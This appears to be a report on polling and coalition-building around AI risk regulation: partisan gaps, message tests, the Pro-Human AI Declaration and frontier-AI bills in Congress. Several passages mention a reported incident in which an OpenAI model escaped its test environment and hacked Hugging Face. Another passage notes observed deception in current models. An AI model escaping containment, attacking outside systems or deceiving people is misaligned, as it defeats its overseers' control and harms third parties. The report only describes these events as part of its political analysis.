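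The gap probably exists because the Politico poll had no "slow down" option, so many people who wanted AI to go slower picked the pause. If that explains the whole 18-point difference, about two in five of the people who chose "slow down" would support a pause when the only alternative is to keep building. This estimate is rough because the polls had different samples and wording. Quinnipiac also attached a condition to stopping, which should have made that option easier to accept. A campaigner could truthfully say that 30% of Americans want to stop, that 48% want a pause, or that 77% want to stop or slow down.

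Mentioning China changes the answers again. Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Politico's respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind. But Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose careful development. Fox did not tell voters that the United States might lose its lead if it chose caution.

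*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. In that poll, 58% opposed companies building superintelligence, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. In the Future of Life Institute's own polling, 64% supported a softer position, that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in support of this figure. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute.

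Campaigners also pay for polls about regulation. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Overall support was 68%, compared with the 86% that Quinnipiac found for safety standards, so campaigners' polls do not always show the most support for regulation. *Trump and AI* does not name a sponsor, but its method is almost identical to that of the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026).

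The wording of a poll question can also sway respondents. Public Citizen (2026), which campaigns for regulation, cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The Program for Public Consultation (2025) was more careful, describing experts' fears of uncontrollable AI and then telling respondents that other experts consider those fears exaggerated.

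Party gaps ranged from almost nothing to 24 points, and were larger on questions about how fast AI is moving and how serious the danger is. Labow's figures in this table come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which reports polling by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

| Question | Source | Date and sample (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
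|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison | July | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September, 1,007 likely voters | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | Landymore | September, over 2,000 adults | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| AI development should pause | Landymore | September, over 2,000 adults | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | 14 |
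| Worried about losing work to AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March, those with jobs among 1,330 adults | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI risks are very serious | YouGov | 18–21 September, 1,401 registered voters | 53% | 29% | 24 |

### How much AI matters when people vote

Most voters had more pressing concerns than AI, at least early in 2026. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance to voters, though its importance had risen more over the previous year than that of any other issue.

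Polls about hypothetical candidates are much more encouraging for advocates. The Daily Signal (2026) cites one in which 77% of voters preferred a candidate who protects minors to one who wants no restrictions on AI. Few politicians would say they want no restrictions, however. Voters also give up nothing by agreeing with a position in a poll, so the November midterms were a harder test of their support.

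Neither party has a clear lead in voters' trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, a gap within the margin of error. In an AP-NORC poll that let people reject both parties, 39% did, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. These results leave room for a non-partisan campaign, but they also give each party a reason to try to claim the issue.

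### Britain and the rest of Europe

The *UK AI Compass* found voters who are worried about AI leaving Labour for both Reform UK and the Greens, so concern in Britain seems to be linked to disappointment with the government as much as to being on the left or right. Boffa and colleagues also found no strong polarisation over AI in Germany or Italy, but two countries are weak evidence about Europe as a whole.

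### Which arguments work with each side?

The most detailed evidence on conservatives and liberals comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script so that researchers can see which lines they like. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

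One sequence of topics worked with all four groups. It started with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then moved to the July incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Possible catastrophes came next, followed by specific regulations.

In the first round, the case for catastrophic risk relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face story, and it reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

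Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Engagious also publishes no effect sizes and does not name its sponsor. The tests are useful for finding arguments worth trying, but they can't show how many voters those arguments would persuade.

National security mattered more to conservatives, who worried that China might get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to continue, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. If that holds more widely, the Republican preference in the Fox poll for acting independently may be less of an obstacle to a treaty than it looks.

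Conservatives also accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the specific measures too, though some expected companies to ignore them. In the first round, people supported the proposed measures whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. The measures included government testing, incident reporting and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, but they did not include a pause.

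*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested different message themes on a larger sample of 1,063 people. Jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot easily picture themselves in such a scenario. Extinction also came last in Social Change Lab's British trial. Engagious says extinction can still work later in a message, once the listener has heard about a real incident.

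Conservative organisers have already organised around concern for children. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) describes the launch of the Alliance for a Better Future, a coalition for children's online safety and stronger AI laws. Religious arguments are harder to judge, because neither Engagious nor Blue Rose reports testing them.

Blue Rose tested more than 1,000 videos on many subjects to measure how much each one raised support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics. One example promised a guaranteed new job to anyone replaced by AI, paid for by corporations and billionaires, and said of political opponents, "They work for the bots. We work for you." Such messages may help a Democratic candidate, but their effectiveness should worry a campaign that needs Republican support.

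### Different advertisements for different audiences

The Alliance for Secure AI applied this kind of research in June 2025 with a six-figure advertising campaign in the Washington area. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes two versions of the campaign.

The version for Fox News and Newsmax showed the Republican senator Ted Cruz asking Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity", which Musk put at about 20%. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, then warned that productivity gains for technology companies meant eliminating workers. Viewers of MSNBC and CNN instead saw the journalist Ezra Klein and Senator Bernie Sanders talk about jobs.

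According to The Hill, the conservative audience heard about extinction and the liberal audience heard about work. That choice looks odd in light of later research. Harris voters were somewhat more likely than Trump voters to see a serious chance of extinction, and warnings from Musk and other company leaders did not move conservatives in the Engagious groups. However, the advertisement also included Cruz and Bannon, who may have been more persuasive to conservatives.

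Brendan Steinhauser, the Alliance's founder, defends the broad approach in International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*, saying, "We talk to everyone." The objection is that telling each side something different leaves the campaign without a common message. A liberal who learns only about jobs might support the Alliance without knowing that it also fears a catastrophe. Lawmakers might also hear such different complaints from their voters that they cannot see a shared demand.

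The Alliance's tailoring seems fairly mild. Both advertisements ran in public and warned about jobs, and they differed mainly in who delivered the warning. It would be more troubling if the group made promises to one side that it would not repeat to the other.

Tailoring arguments to their readers may not make them much more persuasive. Argyle et al. (2025) used GPT-4 to write arguments about immigration and schools for people who disagreed with them. The arguments changed some minds, but the researchers found no evidence that customising them to each reader's traits and beliefs worked better. This is only partial evidence against the Alliance's approach, because choosing a messenger whom conservatives trust is a different technique.

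### How a neutral issue becomes partisan

Most people do not have time to study every policy, so they often look to politicians they trust. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge generous and strict welfare plans. When the students learned which plan their party supported, they tended to support it too, even when it went against their usual views.

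How much party influences voters may depend on the circumstances. A 2016 experiment by Mullinix, described in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), varied three things: how polarised the parties seemed, which party endorsed a policy, and how important the result was to the reader personally. Its premise was that people pay more attention to party when the parties seem polarised, and more to what a policy would do when the result matters to them personally. This gives AI campaigns another reason to connect the issue to people's own lives.

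When leaders take sides on an issue, voters can move apart along party lines, as happened with climate change. In late 1997, before negotiations on the Kyoto treaty, the Clinton administration campaigned for action on global warming. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000), in *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming on American public opinion*, surveyed Americans before and after that debate. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it.

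The division over global warming grew over the next decade. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that its effects had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with only about four in ten Republicans. The precedent is worrying for PauseAI, which wants an international treaty, because an early split came while a president of one party was promoting one.

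Party leaders have only partly taken sides on AI. Rothschild reports that Trump wants to develop AI as fast as possible and has attacked "doomers" online, while other Republicans are more cautious and Democrats have no common plan. Republican voters have not all followed Trump. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of them approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved of his AI policy.

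AI could also become partisan through arguments that have little to do with catastrophe. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) examines how Fox News discusses the risks of AI, and its title illustrates the coverage. Someone who thinks "AI safety" is a plan to censor conservatives has a reason to oppose it, even if they have never considered extinction.

Views of regulation may depend on who would do the regulating. In one Fox News poll, 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement had confidence in the federal government to regulate AI properly, compared with 36% of all voters. That confidence might fall under a Democratic president.

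### Is the gap getting wider?

The available polls do not show that the partisan gap is growing. The gaps of 22 and 24 points in September 2026 are large, but they come from different questions, and only asking the same question repeatedly would reveal a trend.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that the partisan gap in support for regulating AI halved between 2022 and 2023, from 32 percentage points to 16. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. But these were local officials rather than ordinary voters, and the surveys came before Trump returned to office and began to push for faster AI development.

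Recent changes in opinion are clearer by age than by party. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and that views worsened most noticeably among young adults. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports a similar rise in young people's concern. If a party divide opens up, the most useful group to track will probably be Republicans who are still unsure about Trump's AI policy.

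## How have campaigns brought political opponents together?

Voters in both American parties worry about AI, but shared worry isn't enough to make them act together. Someone has to find a demand that rival groups will all endorse, and the groups then have to keep supporting it when that requires sacrifices. US campaigners have found such demands several times since 2025. They have won their widest support for blocking an unpopular proposal and for general principles, and much less for any particular law.

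### The Senate votes 99–1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Donald Trump's main tax and spending bill. It included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their own AI laws, an early attempt at federal preemption. Supporters said fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Senate rules limited the bill to budget matters, so Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants.

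Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors signed another. Steve Bannon attacked it on his show. Child-safety charities, unions and AI risk campaigns lobbied against it. They were mostly protecting different laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to save her state's ban on using AI to imitate musicians' voices. Parents wanted rules for chatbots, and AI risk groups wanted states such as California and New York to be free to regulate the most advanced models. All of them would have lost something under the moratorium, so they could oppose it without agreeing on what good regulation looks like.

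The coalition nearly lost Blackburn at the end of June, when she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety and performers' likenesses. Other opponents told her the exceptions were too weak, and she abandoned the deal about a day later. In the early hours of 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against.

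The margin exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Once the deal collapsed, the moratorium had little chance, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote is good evidence that preemption with no federal safeguards was unpopular in the Senate, but it doesn't mean that 99 senators wanted strict rules for AI companies.

### Preemption becomes a bargaining chip

Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill later that year, but gave up. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to review state rules that could hold back AI. The order also created a task force to challenge such rules in court, and the administration announced the task force on 9 January 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so in March 2026 the White House published a policy framework in which it asked Congress for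 preemption.

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would nullify the order and stop agencies from spending money on it. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Beyer accused the White House of trying to kill state laws "without setting even minimally acceptable federal guardrails". His Senate ally Brian Schatz blamed "President Trump and Republicans". AI Law Wiki names four House cosponsors, all Democrats.

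Nine months earlier, nearly every Republican senator had voted to protect state AI laws. The issue had changed little, but Republicans who supported Beyer's bill would have been voting to overturn their own president's order. Republicans outside Congress had more freedom. Also in March, the Future of Life Institute announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful AI companions.

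The next proposal offered something in return for preemption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, leading AI companies would face transparency and auditing requirements, and states would lose their broadest powers over AI. Both parts would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

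Safety advocates objected to the compromises in the bipartisan AI draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it.

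This kind of offer strains a coalition more than the 2025 moratorium did. A group that cares mainly about catastrophe might reasonably give up many state laws in exchange for strong federal control of the most advanced models, but a parents' group that depends on state chatbot laws would lose them and get little in return.

Americans for Responsible Innovation tried to keep these groups together with a coalition letter in September 2026, which asked for strong federal rules that leave state powers alone. The signatories went beyond defending state laws and told senators that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". This is the main fear of the AI risk campaigns, and groups with quite different priorities had now endorsed it, including Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology, and Common Cause, which works on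 elections and government ethics.

### A one-sentence statement on superintelligence

Opponents of the moratorium didn't have to agree on how AI should develop. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked people to take a position on that question with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence of about thirty words calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists and the public agree.

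The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and five Nobel laureates. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, and so did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and the businessman Richard Branson also signed.

The statement was short enough that no signatory had to give up much. It did not define superintelligence, name an enforcer, or specify whether the United States should stop before China did. People who feared extinction and people who resented Silicon Valley could both sign without agreeing on a reason. But the statement also gave campaigners little to hold signatories to. A politician could sign it and still oppose every bill that put it into practice, by objecting to the details.

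### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration put different demands together

The institute next tried a longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Groups wrote it over several in-person workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans, according to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The declaration has 33 principles in five groups, which deal with human control over AI, the danger of too much power in too few hands, AI's effects on human life, personal freedom, and what AI companies should answer for.

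Organisations that backed the Declaration at its launch on 4 March included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and a parents' group called Parents RISE!. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio signed again. By early December 2026 the Declaration had the support of 908 individuals and 313 organisations.

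Most of the Declaration's contents were already familiar to the people who signed it. The AI risk side had the longest record of published positions. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute published the *Asilomar AI Principles*, and several lines in the Declaration repeat them almost word for word, including the line that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The Declaration's principle on superintelligence closely follows the October 2025 statement.

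Christian groups had reached some of the same positions by different reasoning. Southern Baptist leaders and other evangelicals said in a 2019 statement of principles that technology should never have human identity, worth or moral agency, and that people must not hand their moral responsibility over to AI. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) warned against presenting AI as a person and against leaving a few powerful companies in control of it.

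Child-safety campaigners had based their work on particular cases. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, sued the company behind it in 2024. Common Sense Media concluded in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. The unions' demands are the easiest to identify because the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, published its own statement alongside the Declaration.

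In the table, "in part" means a camp had asked for a narrower or vaguer version of the demand before March 2026. A dash means the demand was not prominent in the camp's campaigning.

| Demand in the Declaration | Labour unions | Christian groups | Child-safety groups | AI risk groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | – | Some leaders | – | Yes |
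| People can override AI and switch it off | In part, at work | In part | – | Yes |
| Independent safety standards and oversight | In part | – | In part, for products children use | Yes |
| Developers are legally liable for harm | In part | – | Yes | Yes |
| No chatbots that exploit children's emotional attachment | – | In part | Yes | – |
| No legal personhood for AI | – | Yes | – | – |
| AI's economic benefits are shared broadly | Yes | In part | – | Yes |

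None of these demands was already central to all four camps. The Declaration mainly combines the camps' separate demands. The evangelicals get a line against AI personhood, the parents get several on children, and each accepts the others' lines in return. This is easier than finding a compromise because nobody has to drop anything, but it also means that a signature reveals little about which of the 33 principles a group would spend money or time on. In the Future of Life Institute's own version of the text, the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, signatories agree only "with the spirit of" the principles. That may explain how Mustafa Suleyman could sign even though he runs Microsoft's AI division, which set up a team in November 2025 to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

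The AFL-CIO's institute also said it supported the spirit of the principles, then listed other things it wanted, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research. None of these is among the 33 principles. The institute also stressed the technology's limitations and said that AI does not supersede the knowledge and hands-on work many jobs require. AI risk groups believe nearly the opposite, that AI will soon outperform people at almost everything. Both can support safety standards, but they could easily disagree about how urgent the problem is and what the standards are for.

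The Declaration also omits the questions that most divide American politicians. It does not mention a treaty, China, chip exports or federal preemption, and it does not ask for a general pause. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that the institute's pollsters found 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters preferred the Declaration's overall vision to fast, lightly regulated development. Since that vision leaves out the disputed questions, the result does not show whether these voters agree on them.

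### Sanders and Bannon share a stage

Those disputes became public on 15 September 2026, when the institute held a day-long Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Several hundred people came. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes the event's purpose as convincing Congress to work faster. The timing was good because the Hugging Face incident was still recent and several leaders of AI companies had endorsed slowing down over the previous weekend.

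Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, lists a programme about as varied as the Declaration's signatories. The speakers were due to include Blackburn, who had led the fight against the moratorium, and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The programme also included the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, two Hollywood actors and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears.

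Some speakers had aims that fit awkwardly with a non-partisan event. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi she hoped Democratic politicians would make safety as important as innovation, and thought this could "turn the tide" in the election. Garcia wanted Congress to protect children from social media as well as AI. She warned lawmakers against passing a bad AI law in place of a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, saying, "we don't trade lives". An AI risk group that wanted to accept a deal like the Obernolte–Trahan draft would probably have to argue with her.

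Sanders and Bannon agreed most clearly about power. Sanders called the regulation of AI "as American as apple pie" and said Congress had been asleep under both parties. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) also describes a sharp split over China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to first "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and deny China American chips and technology, then turn to rules at home.

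They also disagreed about who should act in Washington. Sanders was about to introduce a bill, but Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action" (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

In theory, the United States could combine the two plans by cutting off chips to pressure China, then restoring some access once both countries had accepted inspections. Neither man seems to have proposed this. Bannon called for an immediate cut-off whatever China offered, and China may be unwilling to let inspectors into its data centres just after losing access to chips.

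Both plans also depended on Trump, since only a president can negotiate a treaty or sign an executive order. Neither plan had his support a week later, when he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win overall.

The disagreement over a treaty does not follow party lines exactly. The best-known conservative on the stage did not want one, but Brendan Steinhauser, the former Republican campaign manager who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, had called two weeks earlier for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. In the Engagious tests, most of the conservative men who feared Chinese competition also supported a binding agreement.

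### The Sanders–Casar ban and the Beyer bills

Sanders and Casar unveiled the text of their bill on 23 September, three weeks after announcing it as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit their plans before development and get the department's approval before releasing a system. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

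The permanent ban may be wider than its name suggests. News reports described it as covering AI that exceeds human ability, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That would cover AGI as well. The bill also bans systems with what its sponsors call precursor characteristics, such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Researchers have already observed deception in existing models, so the reach of that clause would depend heavily on how regulators interpreted it.

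Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Alliance for Secure AI did not. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Steinhauser of the Alliance, who said the sponsors "deserve credit" but "a more measured approach is necessary". His group has to keep its Republican contacts, who would be hard to persuade to support a bill from the Senate's best-known socialist and the chair of the Progressive Caucus. But the Alliance's later lawsuit sought something close to a pause, so the group may have objected to the bill's politics as much as to its strength.

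Beyer has tried to find Republican partners for smaller steps. In March 2026 he introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would make companies disclose information about their training data and how their models work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, SAG-AFTRA and Mental Health America endorsed it, according to Capitol Releases. On 16 September, the day after the Assembly, he and Trahan led a letter from seven Democrats and three Republicans that urged House leaders to act on AI before "true catastrophes occur". Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) presents this as a push for existing bipartisan bills, and the letter proposed no new law.

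On 19 November, Beyer released his most ambitious proposal, an outline for a SAFE AI Act, with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a law that would require developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. The government could use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

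The two approaches differ most when nobody has yet shown whether a new model is safe. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop development of the most advanced systems until the government has rules in place and approves the systems, while the SAFE AI outline would let development continue unless the government finds a reason to intervene. People who think the first uncontrollable system might give little warning will find the SAFE AI approach too slow, while those who doubt that such a system is near will see little reason to shut down an industry in advance.

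Several other members of Congress have introduced bills closer to Beyer's approach than to Sanders's. Trahan and Obernolte turned part of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Common Dreams contrasts the Sanders–Casar plan with the Stop Rogue AI Act, which was announced the same day and would set voluntary guidelines.

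| Bill | What it would do | Named sponsors | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced AI until rules exist | 1 independent, 1 Democrat | Unveiled 23 September 2026, with no bill number that day |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer) | Require safety frameworks and incident reports; allow emergency orders to stop a model | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | Outline published 19 November 2026; bill text to follow |
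| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (Beyer) | Require disclosures about training data and models | 2 Democrats, 2 Republicans | Sent to a House committee, 26 March 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Require transparency, independent safety reviews and incident reports | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Sent to House committees, 23 July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Make developers keep the ability to shut models down; let the government order it | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Introduced July 2026 |
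| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents | 1 Democrat, 1 Republican | Introduced September 2026 |

Details about the sponsors of Beyer's transparency bill come from LegisLetter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), and details about the FRONTIER Act's sponsors come from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

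Republicans sponsor some of the bills in the table, but not the only one that includes a general pause. Six bills are a small sample, but the pattern fits the Assembly, where people from both sides wanted safeguards but disagreed about which ones. The clearest legislative champions of PauseAI US's main demand are currently on one side of politics, which is awkward for the group. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also backed a pause the day after the Assembly.

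The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed by then lapses and has to start again. The SAFE AI sponsors published their outline with about six weeks left, so they were probably preparing for the next Congress.

### What research on unlikely allies predicts

Political scientists have studied several coalitions of political opponents. Their work helps show whether varied support gets a bill moving, how conservatives come to adopt a cause associated with the left, and why partisans leave a movement.

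In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Geoffrey Lorenz studied how congressional committees choose which bills to consider, since they ignore most of those they receive. He gathered interest groups' positions on thousands of bills from 2005 to 2014 and measured how varied each bill's supporters were. Committees were more likely to consider a bill when its supporters came from many different industries and causes. The number of supporters and their campaign contributions did not seem to matter much. Lorenz argues that committee chairs have little time and see varied support as a sign that a bill could pass.

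This is encouraging for a coalition of unions, churches and parents. It also suggests that the variety of the Declaration's 313 organisations matters more than their number, but that variety will achieve little until they support the same bill. Beyer's transparency bill is a small example of what Lorenz's results favour, since its backers include an AI policy group, an actors' union and a mental health charity. LegisLetter recorded no progress on the bill beyond its referral to committee.

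Lorenz's evidence is limited here because he measured variety among interest groups rather than support in both parties, and a bill that gets a committee's attention is still far from becoming law. Groups may also prefer to back bills that already look likely to advance, in which case their support would partly result from a bill's prospects.

In *Prison Break* (2016), David Dagan and Steven Teles used interviews and documents to trace how American conservatives, after decades of demanding longer sentences, came to support sending fewer people to prison. Trusted conservatives persuaded other conservatives with arguments from their own tradition. They argued that prisons were an expensive government programme that failed, and they appealed to the Christian belief in redemption. Compromise between moderates played little part. One early figure was Chuck Colson, an aide to Richard Nixon who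 went to prison and then founded a Christian ministry for prisoners. Liberals supported many of the same reforms for their own reasons.

Supporters of the SAFE AI Act give somewhat different reasons for backing it. Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself, while Maloy emphasises that the act leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The Institute for Family Studies and the National Association of Evangelicals can also make a conservative case to people who would not listen to Sanders.

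A joint appearance with Sanders is less obviously useful. It attracts reporters and may reassure undecided people that the issue isn't partisan. But Dagan and Teles suggest that the most important persuasion happens inside conservative organisations, where a famous socialist would not help and might do harm. Geoffrey Cohen's experiments on party endorsements suggest the same.

Prison reformers also had more favorable conditions than AI risk advocates do. Crime had been falling for years, so politicians had less to gain from fighting about it, and states were short of money. AI is becoming more important to voters, which gives each party more reason to claim the issue as its own. Prison reform took many years, and people who expect superintelligence soon do not think they have that long.

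Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas studied how a movement can fall apart after its supporters' party wins. For *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), they surveyed more than 5,000 people between 2007 and 2009 at 27 protests, many of which opposed the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Democrats had filled the anti-war marches while George W. Bush was president. Many stopped coming as their party won Congress and then the presidency, although the wars continued and Barack Obama sent more troops to Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas concluded that hostility to a Republican president had motivated many of these marchers, who lost their reason to march when he left. The members who remained were far fewer and more radical.

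The same could happen to AI risk campaigns if much of their support comes from Democrats who dislike Trump and his friends in the technology industry. Those supporters might relax under a Democratic president who spoke more carefully about AI but let companies keep building. Recruiting from both parties offers some protection, because an election is unlikely to satisfy everyone, but some members will always be under pressure to go easy on their own side. Republicans face that pressure now. The GUARDRAILS Act has no Republican among its named cosponsors, which is an early sign of how they respond when Trump has signed the policy they oppose.

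## Can a campaign stay neutral during elections?

Politicians pay most attention to people who can help or hurt them at the polls. A campaign that never does either has little leverage over a lawmaker who promises to support a pause and then doesn't follow through. But spending money against a candidate makes an enemy of them and usually annoys their party.

The cryptocurrency industry showed how much a single-issue group could gain by rewarding and punishing candidates. Its super PAC, Fairshake, raised a huge fund, attacked candidates who wanted tighter rules and gave money to allies in both parties. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes new corporate super PACs, including those for AI, that copied it. When Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake claimed credit. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop him from returning, but he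 won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of Fairshake's influence came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to fear it.

PauseAI has far less money than that, and charities such as PauseAI US cannot legally spend money on candidates. They need cheaper ways to hold politicians to a position.

### Pledges, scorecards and backing both parties

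A campaign can ask candidates from every party to sign the same pledge, and doing so takes few resources. PauseAI France sought pledges from candidates in the country's municipal elections. Mayors can't sign treaties, so these pledges could not bring about a pause directly, but they give volunteers a reason to meet local politicians, including the municipal councillors who make up most of the electorate that chooses France's senators. However, a candidate who refuses to sign loses nothing unless voters find out.

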